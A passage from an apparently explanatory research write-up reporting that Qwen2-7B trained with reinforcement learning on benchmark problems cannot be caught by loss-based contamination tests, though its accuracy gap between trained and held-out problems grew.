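Dai and colleagues also studied training that rewards correct answers instead of imitating a text. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. They trained Qwen2-7B this way on 640 problems, including 64 from a mathematics benchmark, and held out another 64 from the benchmark. They then tested whether the loss on each problem's reference solution could identify the training problems.

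| Training | AUC of loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 |

Loss was no better than chance after reinforcement learning, but the model's accuracy had changed. The share of attempts it solved rose from 14.1 to 17.0 percent on the training problems and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent on the held-out ones. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 for the final gap. More than half of the growth came from the model getting worse at the held-out problems, which would be an odd effect of contamination and is a reason to repeat the experiment with more problems.

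During this training, the loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56 nats per token for the training problems and by almost the same amount for the held-out problems. This is expected, because the model trained on the questions and on solutions it had written itself, so it never saw the reference solutions and could not memorize them. Someone checking whether a benchmark score is inflated would still want to know that the model had practised on those questions, but they could not tell this from the loss on the reference solutions.
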